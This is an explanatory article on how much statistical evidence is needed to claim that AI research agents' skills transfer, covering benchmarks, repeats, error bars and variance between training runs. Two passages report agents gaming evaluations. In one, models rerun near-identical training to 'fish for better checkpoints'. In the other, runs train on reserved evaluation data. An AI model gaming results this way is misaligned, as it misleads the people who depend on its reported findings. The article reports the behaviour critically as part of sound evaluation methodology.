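# How much evidence is needed to claim that AI research skills generalize

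## What does it mean to say that an AI agent's research skills generalize?

A research agent is a language model, together with the code that runs it, that designs, carries out and interprets machine-learning experiments with little human help. AI companies and academic groups now train these agents on research tasks and often report that the resulting gains generalize, or transfer. They mean that the agent also improves at tasks, and sometimes in whole scientific fields, that it never practised. Some of these claims are about one saved version of one agent on a dozen tasks. Others are about how a training method affects research ability in general, and these need much more evidence, of a kind that costs far more to collect.

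### What a research agent does, and how developers improve it

Yi and Gosai (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Introducing RSI Bench*. Their benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, has 45 tasks from AI research and development. For each task, the agent receives instructions, code, data, a working solution that can be improved, and a script for checking its progress. It has up to 12 hours on an H100, a processor that data centres use to train AI models. The agent edits the code, trains models, measures the results and tries again, running the checking script as often as it likes. When it stops or the time runs out, the grading software scores its submission on a hidden test. The score is the percentage of the distance from the starting solution to a theoretically perfect one that the agent has covered. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of the problems and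 the agent's solution solves 74%, the agent has covered 71% of the distance. In December 2026 the best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, covered 29.7% on average.

Other benchmarks give the agent no starting solution. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) supplies only a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one task, the agent has to write the code for a model, train it and submit its predictions of how similar two pieces of text are.

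Research draws on at least two abilities. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates implementation (writing code, debugging, getting experiments to run) from research taste, which is deciding what is worth trying and what to conclude from the results. The two may generalize differently. Better debugging should help almost anywhere, but a good sense of which experiments to run on language models might be of little use in chemistry. Most benchmarks measure the two abilities together. In TasteVal, the model being tested only proposes and interprets experiments, and the same coding agent implements them for every model.

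An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training, and on its harness, which is the code around the model that controls the agent's search, tools, memory and context. Developers can improve either.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make behaviour like that of the better attempts more likely. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday this way on 242 tasks. Each task was to reproduce a figure from a machine-learning paper without seeing it.

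The alternative is to leave the weights alone and rewrite the harness. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system, AIDE², in which one agent proposes changes to the code of another. The system runs the rewritten agent on a set of tasks and keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the best so far. (Lupidi and colleagues call the search procedure a "scaffold" and reserve "harness" for the software that executes it. Srikanth and colleagues use "harness" for the whole layer, which is the simpler usage.)

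### The parts of a transfer result

In an invented example, a team starts with an agent, A0, and improves it by either method, saving three versions along the way. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Version | Score on 10 tasks used to choose a version | Score on 12 other tasks, 3 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| A0 (starting agent) | 40 | 38 |
| A1 | 46 | not tested |
| A2 (the version the team keeps) | 51 | 43 |
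| A3 | 49 | not tested |

The whole process from A0 to A3 is one training run. Each saved version is a checkpoint, including any accepted rewrite of the agent's code. The ten tasks whose scores the team used to decide to keep A2 are the selection benchmark. The other twelve tasks are a held-out benchmark because they played no part in the training or in that decision. A repeat is one execution of one checkpoint on one task, and the held-out score of 43 is an average over 36 repeats.

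The transfer gain is the improvement over the starting agent on held-out tasks, which here is 43 minus 38, or 5 points. A2's 11-point gain on the selection benchmark does not count as transfer, because the team picked A2 for that score.

If the team trained again from A0 with a different training seed, which sets the random starting conditions, it would get different checkpoints with different scores. Published papers obscure this because they use "seed" in two senses. Srikanth and colleagues report "10 seeds per task" on one benchmark, meaning ten repeats of the same agent, but elsewhere they use three "seeds" to mean three complete runs of the improvement process. A reader in a hurry could easily mistake ten repeats of one agent for ten separately trained agents.

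### Four claims that a transfer gain might support

Someone could draw any of four conclusions from the 5-point gain. They are listed here from weakest to strongest, each with what the team would have to sample and test again to support it.

| Claim | What the team must sample afresh |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint is better than the starting agent on these held-out tasks | Repeats |
| It is better on tasks of this kind | Tasks |
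| The training method reliably produces such agents | Training runs |
| The agent has gained research skill that carries to new fields | Fields |

The same reasoning applies to every row. A claim covers a range of situations, and the evidence has to vary in every way those situations do. Anything the team held constant might be the real reason for the result.

Repeated runs are enough to support a claim about these particular tasks. An agent that attempts the same task twice will usually go about it differently, because language models generate text partly at random and an early choice of experiment affects everything after it. With enough repeats, the team can measure A2's true average on the twelve tasks as precisely as it likes, but it will still know very little about how A2 would do on a thirteenth task.

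To support a claim about research tasks beyond the ones it tested, an evaluation has to treat its tasks as a sample. TasteVal shows how much this can widen the uncertainty. Each model attempts each of its eight tasks six times. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, which means that it reached a given score with less than half the computing time that the best human expert on the task needed. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the uncertainty by redrawing at random from their data, first the tasks and then the repeats within each task, and got a range from 1.15 to 4.37. The model could therefore be barely more efficient than the expert or more than four times as efficient. Even this calculation treats the eight tasks as random draws from frontier AI research, although the designers wrote them to meet a list of criteria.

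A claim about the training method is different because each training run yields one lineage of agents, so a single run is a sample of one however many tasks the team adds. This does not matter to a company that only wants to use A2, but it matters to another laboratory that wants to copy the method and to anyone who wants to predict what the method will produce next year. Additional runs are also the most expensive thing to sample, and Srikanth and colleagues call the further runs and held-out tests that a firm comparison would need "prohibitively costly".

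A claim that an agent's skill carries over to new fields needs evidence from several fields, just as a claim about tasks needs several tasks. Success in one unfamiliar field shows that carry-over can happen there, but not whether that field is typical. Calling the improvement a skill also requires knowing why the agent improved. It might do better in a new field because it designs better experiments, or because it has learned to pace itself within a time limit that happens to be the same everywhere. Both are real improvements, but only the first would survive a change in the time limit. The claim is also about a single agent, so it can be true of A2 even if the next training run would not have produced an agent with that skill. To show that a method reliably produces agents whose skill carries over to new fields, researchers have to sample both training runs and fields.

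### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar fields

Researchers call a held-out task "in distribution" if it is a new example of a kind of task the agent was trained on, such as another data-science contest for an agent trained on such contests. They call it "out of distribution" if it comes from a field that was absent from the training.

The terms "in distribution" and "out of distribution" come from statistics, where a distribution is an exactly specified source of random draws. If a computer generated training tasks by a known random procedure, whether a new task came from the same procedure would be a matter of fact. But research benchmark designers collect tasks from papers, contests and code repositories and discard the unsuitable ones, without specifying a distribution. Calling a task out of distribution therefore requires judging which of its features matter.

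Both systems above illustrate the problem. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on four held-out benchmarks. They label three in-distribution because the selection benchmark contained tasks from the same families. They label the fourth, on weather forecasting, out-of-distribution because the selection benchmark contained nothing on weather or physics engines. But the weather task still consists of editing code to raise a numerical score within a budget, which is what the agent did in all its other tasks. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on machine-learning papers and tested it on papers that apply AI to the sciences, which they also call out-of-distribution. The subject changed, but the task of reproducing a missing figure, the 60-minute limit and the AI judge stayed the same. Readers who think subject matter is what makes research hard will accept both out-of-distribution labels,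 while those who suspect the agents have mastered a format will reject them, and no measurement settles who is right.

Later descriptions of a result can also apply the label "out-of-distribution" too broadly. Only one of the four benchmarks in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* is out-of-distribution, but *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of influential papers on language models, says the system generalizes "out-of-distribution" to all four.

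The underlying language model had learned from vast amounts of internet text before anyone trained it as a research agent, and Lupidi and colleagues warn that models often memorize solutions to benchmarks this way. A field that is new to the improvement process can therefore already be familiar to the model. For all these reasons, a list of what changed between training and testing (subject, type of data, format, time limit, tools, grader) is more informative than the label.

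### How much could be luck

A team's result depends partly on luck, whatever the team samples. The standard terms for describing this luck are easiest to understand with a coin. Someone flips a coin 20 times and gets 14 heads, or 70%. Is the coin biased?

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For 14 heads in 20 flips, it is about 10 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

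A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the measurement, here from just under 50% to just over 90%. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. This interval includes 50%, so a fair coin could still reasonably explain the result.

The p-value, 11.5%, is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided, meaning 14 or more heads or 14 or more tails. People often misread it as the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

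Suppose the experimenter decides in advance to declare the coin biased if either side comes up at least 15 times. A fair coin will meet that condition 4.1% of the time, which is the rule's false-positive rate. Researchers conventionally accept a rate of up to 5%.

Power is the probability that the rule detects a bias when there is one. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the rule will detect the bias in only about 13% of experiments with 20 flips. Raising the power to 80% takes around 200 flips.

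Comparing two checkpoints is like flipping a coin, where heads means the new checkpoint beat the old one on a task. Fourteen wins on 20 tasks is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. A checkpoint that is truly better on 60% of tasks would usually fail a significance test on 20 tasks, so a small evaluation that finds no transfer is weak evidence that there is none. The choice of what to sample also matters a great deal, because ten thousand flips of one coin reveal a lot about that coin but almost nothing about others from the same mint.

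This arithmetic assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of flips beforehand and reported every one. Research agents do not always follow these rules. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

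### Who relies on these claims

Forecasters rely on claims about general research skill. If AI can take over AI research, progress might speed itself up, and estimates of when this could happen depend on how good agents are at research in general, which nobody can observe except through benchmarks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the median date for the arrival of artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive and make it conditional on their tasks reflecting taste in frontier research, a claim about a whole kind of task that rests on eight examples. The trend also depends on the measure used. Frontier models have doubled their taste about every three months since December 2025 as measured by the compute multiplier, but every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration,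 as measured by the final score relative to the expert.

AI companies' safety policies rely on similar inferences. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that is met when AI helps to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company stated in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

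A few days earlier, after studying internal data from Anthropic for 11 weeks, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published its own estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

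## How much of a score difference is noise when each task is run only a few times?

The invented team's 5-point gain came from 12 held-out tasks with three attempts at each. If its agents are about as erratic as research agents in published tests, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least 5 points more than half the time. Working this out takes only the number of tasks, the number of repeats and two measures of spread. The same calculation applies to any comparison of two fixed checkpoints. (How much the checkpoints would change if the team trained again is a separate matter.)

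### Where the noise comes from

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran six agents ten times each at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. An agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory remove the randomness, because the software that runs the models still introduces tiny numerical differences. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

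The choice of tasks adds a different kind of noise, because an improvement to an agent rarely helps equally on every task. For example, a better way of tuning a model's settings might add 30 points on one task and nothing on another, so the average gain depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Differences in difficulty matter much less if both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores.

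A language model used as a judge also adds noise, as in the grading of Falck and colleagues' agent Faraday. Researchers can measure this noise separately by having the judge grade the same attempts again. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and images, three gradings of the same attempts gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one model and 0.79 for another. Three complete reruns of the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. A complete rerun includes a fresh grading, so it should be at least as noisy as grading alone. The second model's standard deviation was lower for the reruns, probably because an estimate from three numbers is imprecise.

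For research agents, the judge seems to matter less. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that scores for 119 logged research runs mostly stayed within 0.1 of each other when the same judge or a different model regraded them. Many research benchmarks avoid judges by running the agent's code on hidden data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the result on a million hidden flights. The scoring error was about a twentieth of the spread between identical runs.

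Regrading the same reports can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not that it is biased. If a judge consistently prefers long reports and training made the agent's reports longer, the bias will look like a gain in research skill.

### The variance of the average gain

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the starting point for most current work on this subject. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and splits the uncertainty in a score into a part from the draw and a part from the model's inconsistency on each question.

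For a comparison of two checkpoints, suppose there are n tasks and each checkpoint attempts each task m times. Each task has a true gain, which is the difference that unlimited repeats would show. These true gains have a standard deviation of τ across tasks. Single attempts by one checkpoint at one task have a standard deviation of σ. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average gain then follows in four steps:

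1. Averaging m attempts by one checkpoint at one task leaves a variance of σ²/m.
2. The measured gain on that task is the difference between two such averages. Independent errors add up even when the averages are subtracted, so the variance is 2σ²/m.
3. The true gain also varies from task to task, which adds τ².
4. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the total by n.

The result is:

**variance of the average gain = (τ² + 2σ²/m) / n**

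The standard error is the square root of this variance. If a judge grades each attempt once, σ² already includes the judge's noise. The formula assumes that both checkpoints have the same repeat variance. If they don't, the sum of their two repeat variances replaces 2σ², as in Miller's more general version.

In this example, two systems each attempt 20 tasks three times, with scores from 0 to 1. The true difference between their scores varies across tasks with a standard deviation of τ = 0.15, and each system's score varies between repeats of the same task with a standard deviation of σ = 0.30. Variation across tasks contributes 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance for each task, and variation between repeats contributes 2 × 0.30² / 3 = 0.06. Dividing the sum by 20 gives 0.0041, so the standard error of the average score difference is √0.0041 = 0.064, or 6.4 points out of 100.

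If the team measures an 8-point gain, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the new checkpoint could be much better or slightly worse. For 80% power, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 18 points here. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and the true gain has to be another 0.84 above it for the measured gain to clear the threshold four times out of five. An evaluation of this size would detect a true gain of 8 points less than a quarter of the time.

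More repeats help, but only up to a point:

| Repeats of each checkpoint on each task | Standard error (points) | True gain needed for 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 28 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 18 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 9 |

Repeats shrink only the second term of the formula, so even with unlimited repeats, the team could not reliably detect an average gain much below 9 points.

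The team can calculate its error bar without knowing τ and σ by dividing the standard deviation of the 20 measured gains, one per task, by the square root of 20. This works because those gains already include both kinds of noise. Separate estimates of τ and σ are useful for planning, because they show how much it would help to run each task more times.

This calculation depends on subtracting scores task by task, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Suppose each checkpoint's true scores on the 20 tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, because some tasks are much harder than others. A team that compared the two overall averages, each with its own error bar, would get a standard error of 9.6 points instead of 6.4. Pairing requires no extra runs, yet many technical reports give only separate error bars for each model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives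 an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models have to differ by 11 points for a significant result with separate error bars, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and enough repeats.

Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between repeats usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than variation between tasks. In the worked example, the difference between two single attempts likewise has a standard deviation of 42 points from repeats and 15 from tasks. But Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the gain might vary more from task to task on research tasks with graded scores.

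Even large benchmarks have limited precision. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under similar assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even if scores don't vary between repeats, and research benchmarks rarely have a tenth that many tasks.

### Measured noise on research tasks

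A repeat standard deviation of 30 points may look pessimistic, but published results suggest that it is about right.

The clearest figures come from Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*. They took five prominent conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to find a method of its own. A score of 1 means that the agent matched the paper's result. The agent had three runs at each task:

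| Task | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

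Averaging the variances gives a typical standard deviation of 0.37 across repeat runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues also give a figure of 0.28 for the time-series task, which would lower the average to 0.32. Some of these figures may be too low. On the materials-science task, one run scored 0.49 and the other two produced no valid result and counted as zero. The usual sample formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29 for those three scores. The published figure is 0.23, which matches dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two.

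The agent's overall average was 0.39. Treating the five tasks as a sample gives a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.69, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how the agent would do on other papers. The average of the best runs was 0.76, nearly twice the overall average, so it matters whether a paper reports the mean or the best.

Lupidi and colleagues ran each agent at least ten times on each of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench. At 24 hours per run, ten runs per task take 4,800 hours on a high-end processor for a single agent. Much of the variation comes from runs that fail completely. Across 14 agents, about 59% of runs produced a valid submission. Failed runs counted as zero, and the average score was 24.1% of the way from the worst result to the best published one, so valid runs must have averaged about 41%. If an agent submitted 59% of the time and always scored 41% when it did, failures alone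 would produce a standard deviation of 20 points between repeats. This is only an illustration, since some agents fail at certain tasks every time and others almost never do. With ten repeats on 20 tasks, and the values of τ and σ used above, AIRS-Bench could reliably detect a gain of about 13 points.

The figure is similar for software tasks. Several of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over 500 tasks. Averaging over 500 tasks divides the noise by the square root of 500, so the standard deviation on a single task is about 34 points.

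*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found the same inconsistency in scientific work. Agents had to find a published specialist model, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are, and operate it correctly. The researchers varied the agents' instructions, time limits and underlying models, and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration. Configurations with higher scores were also more consistent, so an improved checkpoint may be less noisy than the one it replaces. A team that estimates σ from the old checkpoint alone would then overstate the noise.

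### Error bars over repeats and error bars over tasks

Suppose the team in the worked example runs 30 repeats and again finds an 8-point gain. If it calculates the standard error from the repeats alone, treating the 20 tasks as fixed, it gets 1.7 points, and the gain is more than four standard errors from zero. If it treats the tasks as a sample, it gets 3.8 points, and the gain is barely significant. The first standard error is the right one for claiming that the new checkpoint is better on these 20 tasks, and the second is right for claiming that it is better on tasks of this kind. The two error bars look the same on a chart, so a paper has to state which one it shows.

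Wang gives a simple, extreme example. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and score 50 and 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. An error bar computed from repeated runs therefore has zero width, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals reported by Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because they are based on repeated runs alone.

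Sometimes only the narrower claim matters. A company that wants an agent to speed up one particular training program does not care about other programs, and Wang accepts that repeated runs are enough when the goal is to solve specific important problems. A related argument for small, hard benchmarks is that nobody would object to a sample size of one if an agent solved a famous open problem. Wang replies that such a success would be convincing because it was so unlikely beforehand, so in most of these evaluations the agent will fail and we will learn nothing. Once agents succeed some of the time, the ordinary standards of evidence apply.

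I think Wang's reply is right for transfer claims, which are comparisons. In ResearchGym, one of the 15 runs beat both the strongest method supplied with the task and the paper's own result. This proves that the agent can beat them, but it is very weak evidence that the agent does so more often than an earlier version would.

### Tasks that share a source

The formula divides by n because it assumes the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same paper, dataset or field often are not, since whatever makes an agent better at one tends to make it better at the others.

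Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much precision is lost when observations, here tasks, come from shared sources. If every source supplies k tasks, the design effect is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance between tasks that comes from differences between sources. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which equals the number of tasks when ρ is 0 and the number of sources when ρ is 1.

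*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on real evaluations. For school mathematics problems that share a template and differ only in details such as names and numbers, ρ was 0.74. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Software tasks from the same code repository had much less in common, with a ρ of about 0.035. Even so, a score on 40 tasks from two repositories was only about as precise as a score on 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

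Research benchmarks contain such groups too. The 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench come from 16 datasets. Four tasks ask the agent to predict different properties of molecules in one dataset, and two others share a collection of sentence pairs. An agent that finds a good method for predicting one molecular property can probably reuse it for the other three. If tasks that share a dataset always showed the same gain, the 20 tasks would provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones.

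In a paired comparison, the design effect multiplies only the task part of the variance, because repeats of different tasks remain independent:

**variance of the average gain = (τ² × design effect + 2σ²/m) / n**

Suppose the 20 tasks in the worked example come from five papers, with four tasks each and a ρ of 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, which raises the standard error from 6.4 to 7.6 points and the smallest gain the team could reliably detect with unlimited repeats from 9 to 15 points. The ρ here must describe gains, whereas Qiu's figures describe the scores of single models, and the two can differ a lot. Much of the similarity between software tasks from one repository came from their difficulty, which largely cancels when two checkpoints attempt the same tasks.

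A common way to account for tasks that share a source is to resample whole sources from the data many times and measure how much the average score varies. This fails when a benchmark has only one source. When Qiu tried it on sets of 40 tasks from one repository, every resample gave the same average, so the intervals had zero width and none contained the true score. Differences between sources can't be estimated from one source alone, so Qiu takes an estimate from earlier evaluations and widens the interval accordingly. On single-attempt success rates, the nominal 95% intervals then contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

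A single task in a new field gives only one observation of how well an agent's skills transfer to that field, however many times the agent repeats it. If an agent gains 10 points on a weather-forecasting task, the cause might be a general improvement, something about weather data or something about that particular task. Repeating the task cannot distinguish between these explanations, and adding more weather tasks could rule out only the last one.

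### Very small samples

Using 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval is correct only when the standard error is known precisely. A team usually estimates it from the same data, and a few measurements can fall close together by chance, which makes the estimate much too small. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, called the critical value. It is 2.09 for 20 measurements, 2.20 for 12, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. With three measurements, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean contains the true value only about 81% of the time, even if the noise follows a bell curve exactly.

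The multiplier depends on how many measurements went into the standard deviation. A team that calculates 20 gains, one per task, uses 2.09, while a team that runs the whole benchmark three times and calculates its error bar from the three overall gains uses 4.30. In the worked example, the three-run method would typically give an interval of about 24 points either side of the average gain on those 20 tasks. Measuring how much the three attempts vary within each task, then pooling the results over all the tasks and both checkpoints, reduces the interval to about 11 points either side. In a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats, Wang found that noise estimates based on overall averages had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual questions.

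The confidence intervals that Miller recommends are also unreliable for small sets of tasks that an agent either passes or fails. They rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the data at random, also failed on small samples, as did the standard methods for paired comparisons and for questions that share a source. If an agent passes every task or fails every task, the usual formula gives an interval with no width, so three passes out of three would imply that the agent could never fail.

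For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is compatible with the result when the standard error is calculated from that rate. The agent in ResearchGym beat the supplied methods in one run out of 15, or 6.7%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from −6% to 19%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 30%. Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because the 15 runs came from only five tasks. For paired comparisons and for tasks that share a source, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that represent the pairing or grouping directly.

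Five tasks provide little evidence, whatever the method of analysis. Even if a new checkpoint beat the old one on all five, counting wins as in the coin example would give a p-value of 6.25%, still above 5%. Using the sizes of the gains as well could lower the p-value, but this would require an assumption about how gains are distributed, and five tasks are too few to check it.

### How many repeats researchers now recommend

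Recent papers agree that one run is not enough but differ widely on how many are needed. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs of each configuration. Averaging five runs raises the share of score variance that reflects real differences between their configurations from 46% with one run to about 81%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that 39 to 113 runs are needed. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task and found that scores varied more between repeated runs of the same combination than between the six combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the worse one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

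These recommendations differ mainly because the studies had to detect score differences of different sizes. Some of Wiedmann and colleagues' agents received a complete recipe for the task and others received no help, so the gaps between configurations were large. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents of similar quality, so the gaps were smaller, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. By the same rule, an agent needs about 9 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to show a gain of 2 points and about 36 to show a gain of 1 point. A transfer gain of a few points on a dozen tasks is small, so five repeats will seldom be enough to establish it.

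For this reason, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of repeats before the evaluation, using a power calculation based on the smallest gain that would matter, instead of using a standard number. They also suggest reporting the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts and the share it solves every time. One of their agents solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts and 16% in all five.

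In the flight-delay study, three attempts could not show which agent was better, but keeping the best rule-abiding result of the three reliably produced a better program than a single attempt did. The runs had to be checked for rule violations first, because ten of the 312 had trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the flights they were supposed to predict, and these ten included the seven highest scores.

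Wang asks benchmark makers to publish the result for every question, preferably with several attempts at each. For a research benchmark, that means publishing the score from every run of every task, along with the paper or dataset each task came from. Readers could then calculate the error bar for the claim they care about, even if the original paper reported a different one.

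## Would the gain appear again if the agent were trained again?

Even if the invented team ran enough repeats and tasks to measure its chosen checkpoint, A2, very precisely, it still wouldn't know whether a second training run would produce a similar gain. Repeated training runs score within about a point of each other for some published language-model recipes, but were almost eight points apart for one. Showing that a recipe reliably adds a few points can take three training runs or close to a hundred, depending on how much its scores vary between runs.

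### Why two runs of one recipe diverge

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from its own attempts, so early luck compounds. Suppose the agent happens to try a good way of handling missing data early in one run. Training reinforces the method, and later attempts build on it. In another run, the agent may find that method much later or never.

*WinDOM* (2026), a paper on training small models to locate items on a computer screen, reports three training runs that began with identical weights and settings but used different seeds. The seed determined which 8,000 practice prompts a run used, their order, and the random sampling of the model's words during practice. The final test involved no randomness, so the seed alone caused the differences between the three models' scores, which were up to 0.9 points on tasks like the training ones.

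Fixing the random seed removes the differences between training runs, but it does not show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues make this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), and add that a fixed seed may favour some algorithms over others. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, and five runs with different seeds gave curves that spread widely.

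Agents that rewrite their own harness diverge for a similar reason. A language model proposes the rewrites partly at random, and each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next.

### What more repeats leave out

Suppose an agent's true average gain varies between training runs with a standard deviation of η. For a single training run, the variance from the previous section gains a new term:

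**variance of the average gain = η² + (τ² + 2σ²/m) / n**

Adding tasks (n) or repeats (m) does not reduce η², the variance between training runs. With the earlier values of τ and σ, 500 tasks and ten repeats give a standard error of 0.9 points for one checkpoint. If the standard deviation between training runs, η, is 3 points, the standard error for the method is 3.1 points. The team can't detect this variation from one checkpoint's scores, because a lucky training run that raises every task's score by 3 points leaves the differences between tasks unchanged.

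Published evaluations contain many results from few training runs. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do machine-learning engineering with the help of diagnostic tools. They ran each checkpoint ten times on each of 25 tasks and report no retraining between repeats, so the 250 results in each condition describe a single trained agent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, likewise does not treat a 200-question test as providing 200 training seeds.

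Ignoring variation between training runs can make a p-value far too small for a claim about a method. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares two ways of training models that read images. The new method was ahead by 1.0 point with one training seed and 0.7 with another. Pooling 21,342 answers from both seeds gives a p-value of 0.00027, but treating the two differences as the data gives about 0.11. The paper notes that two seeds only indicate the variance and that its tests on single runs compare specific checkpoints.

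### Lessons from games and simulated robots

Researchers who trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots ran into this problem years before anyone trained research agents. In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. At the time, many papers compared algorithms using five runs or fewer.

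This shows that identical algorithms can look very different, but not how often they do. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions will show a much larger gap than others. To estimate the frequency, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, took 42 runs of one algorithm on the same cheetah task, repeatedly drew two random groups, and tested for a difference between them. Because every run used the same algorithm, any difference they found was a false positive. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time.

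Researchers can also miss real differences when they compare only a few training runs. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of the DDPG algorithm. After five runs of each, one variant averaged 4,905 points and the other 3,523, but the standard deviations were about 1,000 and 1,300, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that the test would fail to detect a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs of each variant, and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran each variant ten times, the p-value was 0.0037.

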